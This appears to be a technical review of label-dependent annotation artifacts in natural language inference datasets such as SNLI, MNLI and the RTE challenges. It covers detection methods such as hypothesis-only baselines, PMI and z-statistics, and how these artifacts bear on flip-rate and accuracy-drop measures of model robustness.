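# Do label-dependent artifacts in textual entailment datasets distort measurements of model robustness?

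## Entailment labels and what a robustness score measures

One text entails another if a person who reads the first would conclude that the second is most likely true. To test language models on textual entailment, researchers in natural language processing have collected hundreds of thousands of text pairs, each labeled for whether this relation holds. In many of these datasets, certain words or sentence lengths appear more often with one label than with the others, so a model can often guess the label from surface patterns. Researchers also use these datasets to test robustness, by rewording the pairs and checking whether the model's answers stay the same. If a model can guess the labels from surface patterns, it is unclear whether a robustness score computed on that data can be trusted.

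The answer depends a good deal on how people made the pairs and on which robustness score the researcher chose.

### The task and its labels

The given text is the premise, and the sentence that may or may not follow from it is the hypothesis. *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007) defines entailment by whether a human reader with ordinary knowledge of language and the world would infer from the premise that the hypothesis is most likely true. This is looser than entailment in logic, where the hypothesis must be true in every situation in which the premise is true. Researchers call the task recognizing textual entailment (RTE) or natural language inference (NLI), and Poliak (2020) observes in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* that most of them treat the names as synonyms.

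Take an invented premise: "A nurse drove from Leeds to York on Monday morning." Three hypotheses can stand in three different relations to it.

- Entailed: "Someone travelled to York on Monday."
- Neutral: "The nurse drove to York to visit her sister." This may be true, but the premise gives no reason to think so.
- Contradicted: "The nurse did not leave Leeds on Monday."

Entailment need not hold in both directions. The premise entails that someone travelled to York, but "Someone travelled to York on Monday" does not entail that the traveller was a nurse, went by car or travelled in the morning. *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis, 2009) treats two texts that entail each other as paraphrases, or nearly so.

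The three-way scheme labels each pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The older two-way scheme has only entailed and not-entailed, and researchers convert three labels to two by merging neutral and contradiction into not-entailed. This avoids having to decide whether two sentences describe the same event. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) discusses a premise that reports a boat sinking in the Pacific and a hypothesis that reports one sinking in the Atlantic. If both sentences are about the same boat, they contradict each other; if not, the hypothesis is neutral. Under the two-way scheme, the label is not-entailed either way.

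Merging neutral and contradiction into not-entailed also changes what the scores mean. In a three-way set with equal numbers of each label, a model that always gives the same answer is right on about a third of the pairs. Bowman and colleagues merged the labels of their own dataset and found that always answering not-entailed then scored 66%. A model that switches from neutral to contradiction after a rewording has changed its answer in the three-way task but not in the two-way task.

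### The main datasets

Four collections account for most of the evidence.

- The PASCAL RTE challenges were a series of contests that began in 2005, run at first by a European research network. Annotators built the pairs from the material of applications such as question answering and summarisation. The sets are small (the third has 1,600 pairs) and their main task uses two labels.
- SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, has 570,152 pairs with three labels. The premises are photo captions, and crowd workers wrote the hypotheses.
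- MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus, extends the same method to ten genres of written and spoken English, from fiction to telephone calls. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, collected 433,000 pairs.
- ANLI, or Adversarial NLI, is the work of Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*. Over three rounds, crowd workers wrote hypotheses intended to make a strong model choose the wrong label, and the team trained a stronger model after each round. The test sets hold 3,200 pairs, balanced across three labels.

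A fifth, PaRTE, pairs examples from the first three RTE challenges with paraphrases of them.

In SNLI, MNLI and ANLI, workers saw a premise and a target label, then wrote a hypothesis to fit. SNLI workers had to write one caption that was definitely true of the photo described in the premise, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. RTE annotators more often started from existing text, such as a search result or a system's answer to a question, and then judged it.

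Researchers still test current models on these old datasets. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) gives accuracies on unaltered MNLI of 81.5% for GPT-4o, 80.7% for Mistral Large 3 and 74.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. RoBERTa, a much smaller model from 2019, reached 87.8% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have taught RoBERTa patterns specific to the dataset, including surface patterns, or it may just have taught it where MNLI's annotators drew the line between neutral and contradiction. Either could explain the ranking, and accuracy alone is not enough to tell which does.

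### Label-dependent artifacts

A label-dependent artifact is a pattern in the text that correlates with one gold label (the answer the dataset counts as correct) because of how people made the dataset, not because of the inference. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) named these patterns "annotation artifacts" in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) uses the term "statistical irregularities". The cue is the feature that carries the pattern.

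Negation is the standard example. A worker who has to write something definitely false about a nurse driving to York can do it quickly by adding "not", as in the invented contradiction above. Enough workers did this to make negation more common in contradictions. Williams and colleagues found a negation in 31% of the pairs in MNLI's development set, and 48% of those pairs were contradictions, compared with about a third of the whole set. An artifact shows up as a gap between P(label | cue) and P(label), here 0.48 against roughly 0.33. A model can exploit that gap without seeing the premise, so researchers detect it by training a classifier on the hypotheses alone.

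The gap alone does not prove an artifact. Negation is a normal way to contradict someone, so "not" would be associated with contradiction to some degree in any unbiased sample of English. Gururangan and colleagues make a similar point about the word "animal", which is common in entailed hypotheses. A dog is an animal, and a model ought to learn that. The pattern is an artifact only to the extent that it comes from shortcuts taken by the people who wrote the sentences, and that part is hard to measure exactly.

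Artifacts can also lie in the relation between the two texts. The organisers of the first RTE challenge told annotators to avoid a strong link between entailment and word overlap. PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) reports that the selection erred in the opposite direction, so that pairs whose premise and hypothesis shared nearly all their words were more often not-entailed. Several competing teams noticed this anomaly, which affected the design or performance of their systems.

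Label imbalance is easy to confuse with an artifact. The test set of the third RTE challenge was meant to be evenly split, but 51.25% of its pairs were not-entailed. A model can gain about a point by always giving the more common answer, regardless of how any pair is worded. Balancing the labels removes this gain but does not remove an artifact. SNLI and MNLI have almost equal numbers of each label because workers wrote one hypothesis for each label, yet negation is still associated with contradiction in both.

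A wrong label, unlike an artifact, is a mistake about a single pair. SNLI pairs that went through a second round of checking got a gold label only if at least three of five annotators agreed, and all five agreed on only 58% of these pairs. Some of the dissent is error and some is reasonable disagreement. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to tell the two apart on 500 MNLI items by having annotators explain their labels and then judge whether each explanation held up. Artifacts can exist without any labeling mistakes. Every hypothesis with "not" in it could be labeled correctly and the association between the word and a label would remain, because it comes from which sentences the workers chose to write.

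### What robustness means, and three ways to score it

*Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) defines robustness broadly, as performance on test data whose distribution differs from that of the training data. Paraphrase tests use a narrower sense: a model is robust if its predictions stay the same under label-preserving edits, which change the text but not the correct answer. Replacing "drove" with "travelled by car" in the premise about the nurse is such an edit. Wang and colleagues also describe edits that change the correct label, after which a robust model should change its answer too. They rightly regard the two kinds of test as complementary, since a model that always answers "entailed" passes the first kind perfectly.

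Whether an edit preserves the label is a matter of judgement. When Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023) built PaRTE in *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, they discarded 52 pairs because the rewording might have changed the label, even though crowd workers had approved each paraphrase as similar in meaning to the original. Other researchers use an entailment model for part of the check, accepting a rewording if the model predicts that the old and new versions entail each other. This applies the definition of paraphrase as mutual entailment, but it is slightly circular because the model may have learned from a dataset with artifacts of its own.

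Once the edited pairs exist, there are three common scores.

1. Accuracy after the edit is the share of edited pairs on which the model gives the gold label.
2. Accuracy drop is accuracy on the original pairs minus accuracy on the edited ones.
3. Flip rate is the share of pairs on which the prediction changes, whether or not it was correct to begin with.

The second and third can disagree completely. The table shows ten invented predictions in the two-way task.

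| Pair | Gold label | Prediction before edit | Prediction after edit | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | entailed | entailed | entailed | no |
| 2 | entailed | entailed | entailed | no |
| 3 | entailed | entailed | not-entailed | yes |
| 4 | entailed | not-entailed | entailed | yes |
| 5 | entailed | entailed | entailed | no |
| 6 | not-entailed | not-entailed | not-entailed | no |
| 7 | not-entailed | not-entailed | entailed | yes |
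| 8 | not-entailed | entailed | not-entailed | yes |
| 9 | not-entailed | not-entailed | not-entailed | no |
| 10 | not-entailed | entailed | entailed | no |

The model is right on seven of the ten pairs both before and after the edit, so accuracy stays at 70% and the drop is zero. Yet four of the ten predictions have flipped. Pairs 3 and 7 went from right to wrong, and pairs 4 and 8 went from wrong to right. If L is the number of correct predictions lost, G the number gained and N the number of pairs, the accuracy drop is (L − G) / N and the flip rate is (L + G) / N. In the three-way task, the flip rate has one more term for predictions that move from one wrong label to the other, which don't affect accuracy.

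Real models behave like this. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, the newest from 2025, on paraphrased factual and mathematical questions. Accuracy usually moved by 0 to 5%, while up to 23% of questions changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse. Their "flip rate" has a different denominator from the one above, because they calculate it separately for the questions a model first got right and those it first got wrong. By that measure, the invented model loses two of its seven correct answers, a flip rate of 29%. Flip rates from different papers are comparable only if they are calculated the same way.

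Models with equal flip rates can also lose different amounts of accuracy. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano each changed about 19.5% of their answers under one type of prompt change. Qwen's accuracy fell by 6 points and GPT's by 8, because more of Qwen's changes were from one wrong label to another.

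Many studies of entailment models report robustness as a drop in performance. In *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024) reworded entailment pairs slightly and found average performance losses of 12.92% on data like the training data and 23.71% on other data. The models they tested are now outdated, and such losses don't show how many predictions changed in each direction. Verma and colleagues therefore chose the flip rate, the share of predictions that change. They argue that a robust model should give the same answer when the meaning has not changed, even if that answer is wrong.

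The flip rate has its own weakness because it depends on accuracy. In the two-way task, a flip means that the model was wrong on one of the two versions, so the flip rate cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates. A model that is 97% accurate both before and after the edit can flip on at most 6% of pairs, however it reached that accuracy. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, found that accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency across nine models and six datasets. The arithmetic link between the two explains only part of this. On a set of film reviews, models that were 95 to 97% accurate gave the same answer under all 24 versions of the prompt on 81 to 94% of items. If their errors had fallen at random, they would have done so on only 33 to 54%.

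Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers may need to spend less effort on measuring robustness separately, since it comes with good performance. None of their six datasets is an entailment dataset, and the advice looks risky for data with artifacts. A model can get part of its accuracy on such data from cues such as "not", and those cues may also keep its answers the same when an edit to the input leaves them in place.

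## How to test whether text gives away the label

Any cues that give away the label would be in the dataset itself, so researchers can look for them before measuring any model's robustness. The tests differ in which part of the premise-hypothesis pair they examine and in whether they identify particular words. None can show that a dataset is free of these cues.

### Training without the premise

The usual starting point is the hypothesis-only baseline. The researcher deletes the premise from every pair, trains a new classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis, and measures its accuracy on test pairs kept out of training, because a large classifier can memorise its training data and score well on it even if the labels are random. The researcher then compares this accuracy with the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common label. If the hypotheses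 contained no information about the labels, the classifier could not reliably beat that baseline.

A model's accuracy on hypotheses alone means little without the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. In *PECO*, Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained the model RoBERTa-large on only the hypotheses of SICK, a dataset of rewritten image captions, and it got 60.0% right. Always answering neutral gets 56.0% on SICK, so the hypotheses added only 4 points. On a three-way dataset with balanced labels, the same 60.0% would be about 27 points above always guessing one label.

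The result also depends on the classifier. On SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues reached 67.0% with fastText, which treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and word pairs, and Saxon and colleagues reached 71.6% with RoBERTa-large. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, got 61.6% with ELECTRA-Small, a small pretrained model. The hypotheses were the same each time, so a baseline score is a lower bound on how much they give away about the label.

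A hypothesis-only baseline shows that a cue is enough to label a pair, but not that a model given both sentences uses the cue. For example, a model could solve a pair with "nobody" in the hypothesis from that word or by reading both sentences. Román Jaimes therefore goes too far in arguing that any SNLI accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% probably comes from spurious correlations and not from inference. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026), a study of medical imaging models, makes the same point about partial inputs in general. Saxon and colleagues found a clear case in the third round of ANLI, where their hypothesis-only model scored 48.1% and their model with both sentences scored 49.8%. These close scores do not show that the premise hardly mattered, because the two models were both right on only about 27% of the items. The hypothesis-only model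 alone was right on another 21%, so the model with both sentences was not simply following the same cues.

A high score can also reflect knowledge of the world. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* examines a dataset with hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient". A classifier can learn that experts are sentient and campaigns are not, and it will be right whatever the premise. This defeats the purpose of an entailment test, but it doesn't result from how the annotators wrote.

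Recent datasets often come with a simpler version of the test, in which the researcher gives an existing model only the hypothesis. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset on Southeast Asian culture, reports this test on two versions of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Their F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) were between 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% of random guessing, and the paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. That comparison is weak because "neutral" is a sensible answer to everything when there is no premise. On balanced labels, always answering "neutral" gets 33.3% accuracy but an average F1 of only 16.7%, so the reported scores do not show that the hypotheses are uninformative. Also, unless the models were first trained on SEA-NLI hypotheses, the scores reflect only cues they had already learned.

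Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) show how much training matters in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They studied benchmarks that ask questions about images, and withheld the images. When only prompted, the language model Qwen2-7B scored almost the same on the multiple-choice questions of two benchmarks, 25.5% and 24.2%. They then split each benchmark into five parts, trained the model on four, scored it on the fifth, and rotated until every question had a score. Training raised the score by 13.6 points on one benchmark and 5.4 on the other, a large difference that prompting had missed. The method also works for benchmarks that have no training set, and it isn't specific to images.

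### Finding the words that carry the label

A baseline score does not identify the cue. To find out which words go with which label, the simplest measure is a conditional probability:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

One test uses the labeled training set to compute the probability of each label given each word in the hypothesis. For example, if "asleep" occurs in 100 hypotheses and 83 of them are labeled contradiction, p(contradiction | asleep) is 0.83.

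The measure is unreliable for rare words. A word that occurs once always has a probability of 1.00 for one label. Even a word that occurs five times in a balanced three-way dataset has about a 1.2% chance of appearing under only one label by luck, so 10,000 such words would produce around 120 false alarms. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* therefore drops words with fewer than five occurrences, an arbitrary cutoff, and sorts the rest by frequency. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, sort the same way and list only words with a probability of at least 0.8, which is also arbitrary.

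Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) equals the logarithm of p(label | word) / p(label). When the labels are balanced, p(label) is the same for all of them, so PMI ranks words exactly as the conditional probability does, and rare words can still score high by chance. Gururangan and colleagues reduced this problem by smoothing, which meant adding 100 to each word's count under each label. A word that occurs five times, always in contradictions, has a PMI of 1.10 before smoothing (in natural logarithms). Afterwards its counts are 105 out of 305, which gives a probability of 0.34 and a PMI of 0.03. A word that occurs 1,784 times, always in contradictions,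 drops only from 1.10 to 1.00. Smoothing by 100 therefore favours words that are both common and strongly skewed towards one label.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replaced the cutoffs with a significance test. Let p̂ be the observed share of a word's occurrences that have a given label, p0 the share expected if the word gave nothing away, and n the number of occurrences. Then

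z = (p̂ − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0) / n)

The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, so z is the number of such deviations between the observed share and the expected one. Suppose 60% of a word's occurrences in a balanced two-way dataset are in entailed pairs, so p̂ = 0.60 and p0 = 0.50. With n = 900, the denominator is 0.5 / 30 = 0.0167 and z is 6.0. With n = 25, the denominator is 0.5 / 5 = 0.10 and z is 1.0. The same 60% share could easily be due to chance at n = 25 but not at n = 900.

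For SNLI, Gardner and colleagues set p0 to 1/3 and tested all 28,000 words in the vocabulary. At a significance level of 0.01, about 280 words would pass by chance, so they divided the level by 28,000 (the Bonferroni correction), which puts the cutoff at a z of about 5. With the same cutoff and p0 = 0.50, a word that occurs 900 times needs the same label in about 58% of its occurrences to pass, and a word that occurs 100,000 times needs it in only 50.8%. A word that occurs 25 times needs the same label every time.

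When labels are unbalanced, p0 should be the label's share of the dataset. *CKBP v2* (2023), a benchmark for commonsense knowledge, uses this value and excludes words that occur fewer than 20 times.

### Why small skews in common words matter

Which cues appear important depends on the measure. The table shows the measures for four two-word phrases in SNLI's training data, based on counts that Román Jaimes published. The last column is the number of contradictions beyond the one third expected by chance. The published phrase shares are rounded to two decimals, so the figures derived from them are approximate.

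| Phrase | Occurrences | Share that are contradictions | PMI, unsmoothed | z | Extra contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody has | 340 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 26 | 230 |
| nobody is | 1,784 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 60 | 1,200 |
| in the | 33,127 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 34 | 2,900 |
| man is | 56,721 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 13 | 1,500 |

The phrase "in the" has a low PMI, but it has a higher z than "nobody has" and more extra contradictions than any other phrase in the table. Román Jaimes regards "in the" as noise and designed a measure that multiplies the logarithm of the probability ratio by the logarithm of the frequency, so that such phrases drop out of the top ranks. That is reasonable for making a readable list of annotators' tricks, but it discards too much for estimating how much a model could gain from cues. A phrase that raises the probability of contradiction from 33% to 42% in tens of thousands of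 hypotheses has a substantial total effect, and a classifier can combine it with many others.

Gardner and colleagues tested whether models pick up these small skews by giving one-word inputs to an ALBERT model fine-tuned on SNLI. In SNLI, the words with the highest z were "for" and "to" for neutral and "there" for entailment. For each label, they compared the model's average probability for that label on the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The average was higher for the high-z words by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the much smaller RTE data, the gap for entailment was 2.2 points. One-word inputs are unnatural, as Gardner and colleagues concede, and models fine-tuned on a single dataset in 2021 are a poor guide to today's large language models, which learn from far more varied text.

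*Competency Problems* also offers a simple model of how the skews arise. A worker drafts pairs from an unbiased pool with two equally common labels, and discards a fraction r of the drafts that combine a certain word with one of the labels. The worker keeps all the drafts with the other label, so that label's share of the word's occurrences becomes 1 / (2 − r). At r = 1/3, the share is 0.60, as in the worked example above. Gardner and colleagues do not claim that people write this way, only that the result looks similar. Because the share does not depend on n, collecting more pairs from the same workers leaves it at 0.60 while z grows with the square root of n.

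This growth makes z a poor measure of how large a skew is, since trivial skews pass the cutoff in a very large dataset and large ones can fail it in a small dataset. The formula also assumes that occurrences are independent, but a worker who likes a phrase will use it repeatedly, which makes z too high.

Another test is how few words a classifier needs to predict the label. Proebsting and Poliak ranked words with a chi-squared test, another measure of association, and trained classifiers on only the top few. With ten words, a classifier exceeded 60% accuracy on hypotheses written by language models. On SNLI, a ten-word classifier barely beat always guessing the majority class, so SNLI's cues are spread over a larger vocabulary.

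Features other than single words can also give away the label. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) computes z for two-word phrases, hypothesis length, the ratio of hypothesis length to premise length, word overlap between the two texts, and the predictions of a hypothesis-only model. But the test covers only features that someone has thought to check. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* found a dataset in which few common words were skewed, yet a hypothesis-only model still beat the majority class. The researchers read a sample and found that many of the not-entailed hypotheses were ungrammatical.

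### Tsuchiya's test of predictability

Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, turned the hypothesis-only comparison into a significance test. The null hypothesis (the claim the test tries to reject, not the hypothesis sentence) was that the label can be determined without the premise. This claim is meant to look absurd, so that the test will reject it on a sound dataset.

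For each label, a Naive Bayes classifier multiplies the label's overall frequency by the frequency of each word of the hypothesis under that label, then picks the label with the largest product. A sign test compares the classifier with a baseline that always picks the majority class. It takes the pairs that only one of the two gets right and checks whether the wins divide more unevenly than coin flips would. On SNLI, Naive Bayes scored 63.3% and the baseline 34.3%, with a p-value of 5.7 × 10⁻²⁰². Tsuchiya therefore did not reject the null hypothesis and concluded that SNLI has a hidden bias. On SICK, both scored 56.7% and the p-value was 0.65, so Tsuchiya rejected the null hypothesis.

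Tsuchiya's conclusion about SNLI is sound, but the conclusion about SICK doesn't follow from the test. A sign test can reject the hypothesis that two methods are equally accurate, but a p-value of 0.65 means only that it detected no difference. Tsuchiya's procedure treats that result as grounds for declaring the labels unpredictable. The classifier had predicted neutral, the majority class, for 4,919 of the 4,927 SICK test pairs. RoBERTa-large later gained 4 points from the same dataset's hypotheses.

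The difficulty is worse for small datasets such as the RTE challenges. On 800 test pairs with balanced two-way labels, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard error of about 1.8 points. A classifier needs roughly 53% accuracy to beat chance at the usual 5% significance level, so an artifact that raises accuracy by 2 points would often go unnoticed.

### PECO and clusters of similar sentences

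Saxon and colleagues designed PECO ("progressive evaluation of cluster outliers") to find single-sentence label leakage, their name for cases in which one sentence gives away the label of the pair. It needs no list of words or features and runs in five steps.

1. Train a model on complete pairs in the normal way.
2. Feed it only the sentence that annotators wrote, for every test pair, and record the list of numbers with which the model represents that sentence just before it chooses a label.
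3. Compress these lists to 30 numbers each and group the sentences into 50 clusters of similar representations.
4. For each cluster, take the difference between its share of each label and the share in the whole test set, square the differences, and average them over the three labels.
5. Calculate the proportion of clusters whose result exceeds a threshold, let the threshold rise from the lowest result to the highest, and multiply the area under the resulting curve by 100.

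In a balanced dataset, a cluster with equal thirds gets 0 in step 4, a cluster with 80% contradictions and 10% of each other label gets 0.11, and a cluster with a single label gets 0.22. The area in step 5 is the average of these results minus the lowest one, so the published formula would wrongly give a score of zero if every cluster contained only one label. This is unlikely because real datasets have some balanced clusters, but the individual cluster results are still more informative than the single score. They also show a dataset builder which groups of sentences to rewrite.

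Annotators sometimes write the premise instead of the hypothesis. For the entailment version of FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, Saxon and colleagues looked for leakage in the premises. A hypothesis-only baseline would have tested the wrong sentence in each pair.

Their results also suggest a reason to look beyond individual words. XNLI consists of MNLI-style English pairs and their translations into 14 other languages. A model trained only on MNLI's English hypotheses beat the majority class by 21.7 points on the translated hypotheses. Translation replaces English words such as "nobody" and "not", so the model must have relied partly on meaning, such as the tendency of contradictions to deny something.

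It is less certain how well the score tracks leakage. Saxon and colleagues report its correlation with the proportion of full-pair accuracy that a single-sentence model recovers as 0.64 in their results but 0.36 in their discussion. The method also needs held-out data, so datasets that have only a training set require repeated splitting and training.

### Cues that neither sentence contains alone

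A test that reads only one sentence of a pair cannot find a cue that lies in the combination of the two. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrates this with datasets built to fool such tests. In the simplest, they copied each SNLI pair three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced each premise with the name of its label. Every hypothesis occurs once with each label, so a hypothesis-only classifier can do no better than chance, but a model that reads the premise can score 100% without any inference.

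A premise-only baseline would detect a label hidden in the premise. The next dataset encodes the label in two code words, one added to the premise and one to the hypothesis.

| Code word in premise | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

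Each row and each column contains every label once, so the code word in the premise or the hypothesis alone gives no information about the label, but the two together determine it. A classifier that sees only the premise or only the hypothesis therefore cannot use the code, while a model that sees both can use it perfectly.

Real data contain weaker versions. Feng and colleagues trained a classifier based on the language model BERT on SNLI hypotheses and got 70.1% accuracy. Adding the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%. The gain of 4.5 points is 15% of the 29.9% of test items that the hypothesis-only model missed, which they define as the "hard" items of SNLI. One of these items has the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and a premise about a boy who smiles at the camera. The model predicted entailment from the hypothesis alone, but correctly predicted contradiction when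 "camera" was added. The most similar training examples were other premises ending in "camera", paired with hypotheses about children crying, and all of them were contradictions.

Feng and colleagues treat the added noun as an artifact because it looks useless to a human reader. I would not accept that for every item. People tend to smile at cameras, and a noun from the premise is a small piece of real evidence. The 15% therefore probably includes both artifacts and partial but legitimate inferences. The main argument rests on the rigged datasets, so it does not depend on how one interprets this experiment.

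A hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect cues that depend on the premise, such as how many of the hypothesis's words also occur in it. It therefore could not have detected the word-overlap anomaly in the first RTE challenge. The z-statistic can detect such an anomaly if the researcher enters overlap as a feature.

### Does every correlation count as an artifact?

All these tests check for departures from an ideal dataset, and researchers disagree about what the ideal is. Gardner and colleagues define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as the presence of one word, makes any label more likely than another. They argue that language understanding is such a problem. In a film review, for example, "amazing" can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, so a competent reader works out the sentiment from the words in combination. If "amazing" predicts a positive label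 in a dataset, a model can use that word without interpreting the rest of the sentence. On this view, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, whether it comes from a lazy annotator or from the way people normally write reviews.

The position is easiest to defend for entailment, where the label describes a relation between two texts. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) applies the argument only to entailment and duplicate question detection, and calls it "relatively uncontroversial" for these tasks.

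Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that the definition combines two different kinds of correlation. Suppose a site's users like pizza, and one review reads "the pizza was amazing". Both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with a positive label. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" keeps the label positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. Other reviewers may dislike pizza, but hardly anyone uses "amazing" as a complaint. Eisenstein thinks the correlations worth removing are those with words like "pizza", which predict the label even though changing them does not change it.

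Eisenstein concludes that statistics cannot identify an artifact without knowledge of the task. He supports this with a small artificial grammar in which reviews consist of a subject, a verb phrase such as "is" or "isn't", and an adjective. For neither "isn't" nor "great" to predict the sentiment, half of the positive reviews would have to take the form "isn't disappointing" and half of the negative ones "isn't great". People don't write like that, so single words will correlate with labels in almost any natural text, even when annotators have done nothing wrong. In a perfectly balanced set of reviews, neither word alone would predict the label, but changing either one would still reverse it.

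Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, assess a feature by its necessity (how likely the label is to change if the feature changes) and its sufficiency (how likely the label is to appear if the feature is added). Two exclamation marks at the end of a hypothesis score low on both, so a model should ignore them. "Not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. Given a premise that a sum grows over time, "The differential will not grow" is a contradiction, and removing "not" removes the contradiction. A model must take the word into account but should not rely on it alone. High word overlap also scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency.

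I think Eisenstein and Joshi et al. are right about what a model should do, but the stricter standard of Gardner et al. is still useful for screening data. A large z shows that a word could serve as a shortcut, which is worth knowing even if the word also has a legitimate role. It does not show that the model is wrong to respond to the word. To learn that, a researcher has to change the word, or keep it and change the rest of the sentence, and check whether the prediction follows the correct label.

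## Which entailment datasets contain label-dependent artifacts

In most of the entailment datasets that researchers have examined, the hypothesis alone helps predict the label, but how much it helps varies widely. On SNLI, a classifier given only the hypothesis is right twice as often as one that always gives the most common label. On several other datasets, it does no better than that baseline. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* reports the widest early comparison, which trained the same kind of neural network on the hypotheses of ten datasets. The table gives the networks' accuracies in percent on test pairs, except for MNLI, where the figures come from the development set because the test labels were not public. Gains over the baseline are calculated from unrounded figures.

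| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Pairs (about) | Hypothesis only | Most common label | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers wrote them for a given label | 570,000 | 69.0 | 34.3 | 34.7 |
| MNLI | Crowd workers wrote them for a given label | 433,000 | 55.5 | 35.4 | 20.1 |
| SciTail | Existing text, labeled afterwards | 25,000 | 66.6 | 60.0 | 6.5 |
| JOCI | Automatic generation, labeled afterwards | 30,000 | 62.6 | 57.3 | 5.3 |
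| ADD-1 | Edited premises, labeled afterwards | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 0 |
| SICK | Rewritten captions, labeled afterwards | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 0 |
| MPE | Simplified captions, labeled afterwards | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 0 |
| SPR | Converted from another task | 150,000 | 86.6 | 65.4 | 21.1 |
| FrameNet+ | Converted from another task | 150,000 | 61.1 | 57.5 | 3.6 |
| DPR | Converted from another task | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |

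The researchers found no trend that held across the three ways of making a dataset, and SPR gains more than MNLI. It fits the results better to say that the label can often be predicted from the hypothesis alone if the hypothesis's writer already knew the label, as in SNLI and MNLI, or if the hypothesis's truth hardly depends on the premise, as in SPR.

### Hypotheses that crowd workers wrote for a given label

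Workers saved effort when they wrote contradictions for SNLI. The premises are photo captions, and most of the photos show somebody doing something, so a worker could contradict almost any caption by writing that the person was asleep. In SNLI's development set, 88% of the hypotheses with "sleeping" are contradictions, as are 91% of those with "asleep" and 95% of those with "sleeps". Workers also used "nobody", "alone" and "empty" to contradict captions by removing people from the scene. Of the hypotheses with "cat", 84% are contradictions, probably because many of the photos show dogs.

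Gururangan and colleagues found that workers writing entailed hypotheses often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "animal" for a dog or "instrument" for a guitar. Workers also replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least" and left out people's gender. In neutral hypotheses, they added a detail that the photo cannot confirm: an adjective such as "tall", a superlative such as "favorite", or a reason for what is happening. One premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. In the entailed hypothesis, there are "at least three people" on the dock. In the neutral one, she is selling the sticks to support her family, and in the contradiction, she is "not" taking any money.

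No single word accounts for much of the artifact in SNLI or MNLI. Of the five words that Gururangan and colleagues found most closely tied to contradiction in SNLI, none occurs in more than 3.2% of contradictions. The highest such figure in MNLI is 7.6%. Deleting a short list of suspicious words would therefore leave most of the cues in place.

Hypothesis length is also a cue to the label in SNLI. The median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailed. The length cue follows from the workers' other habits, since adding a reason makes a sentence longer and cutting details makes it shorter.

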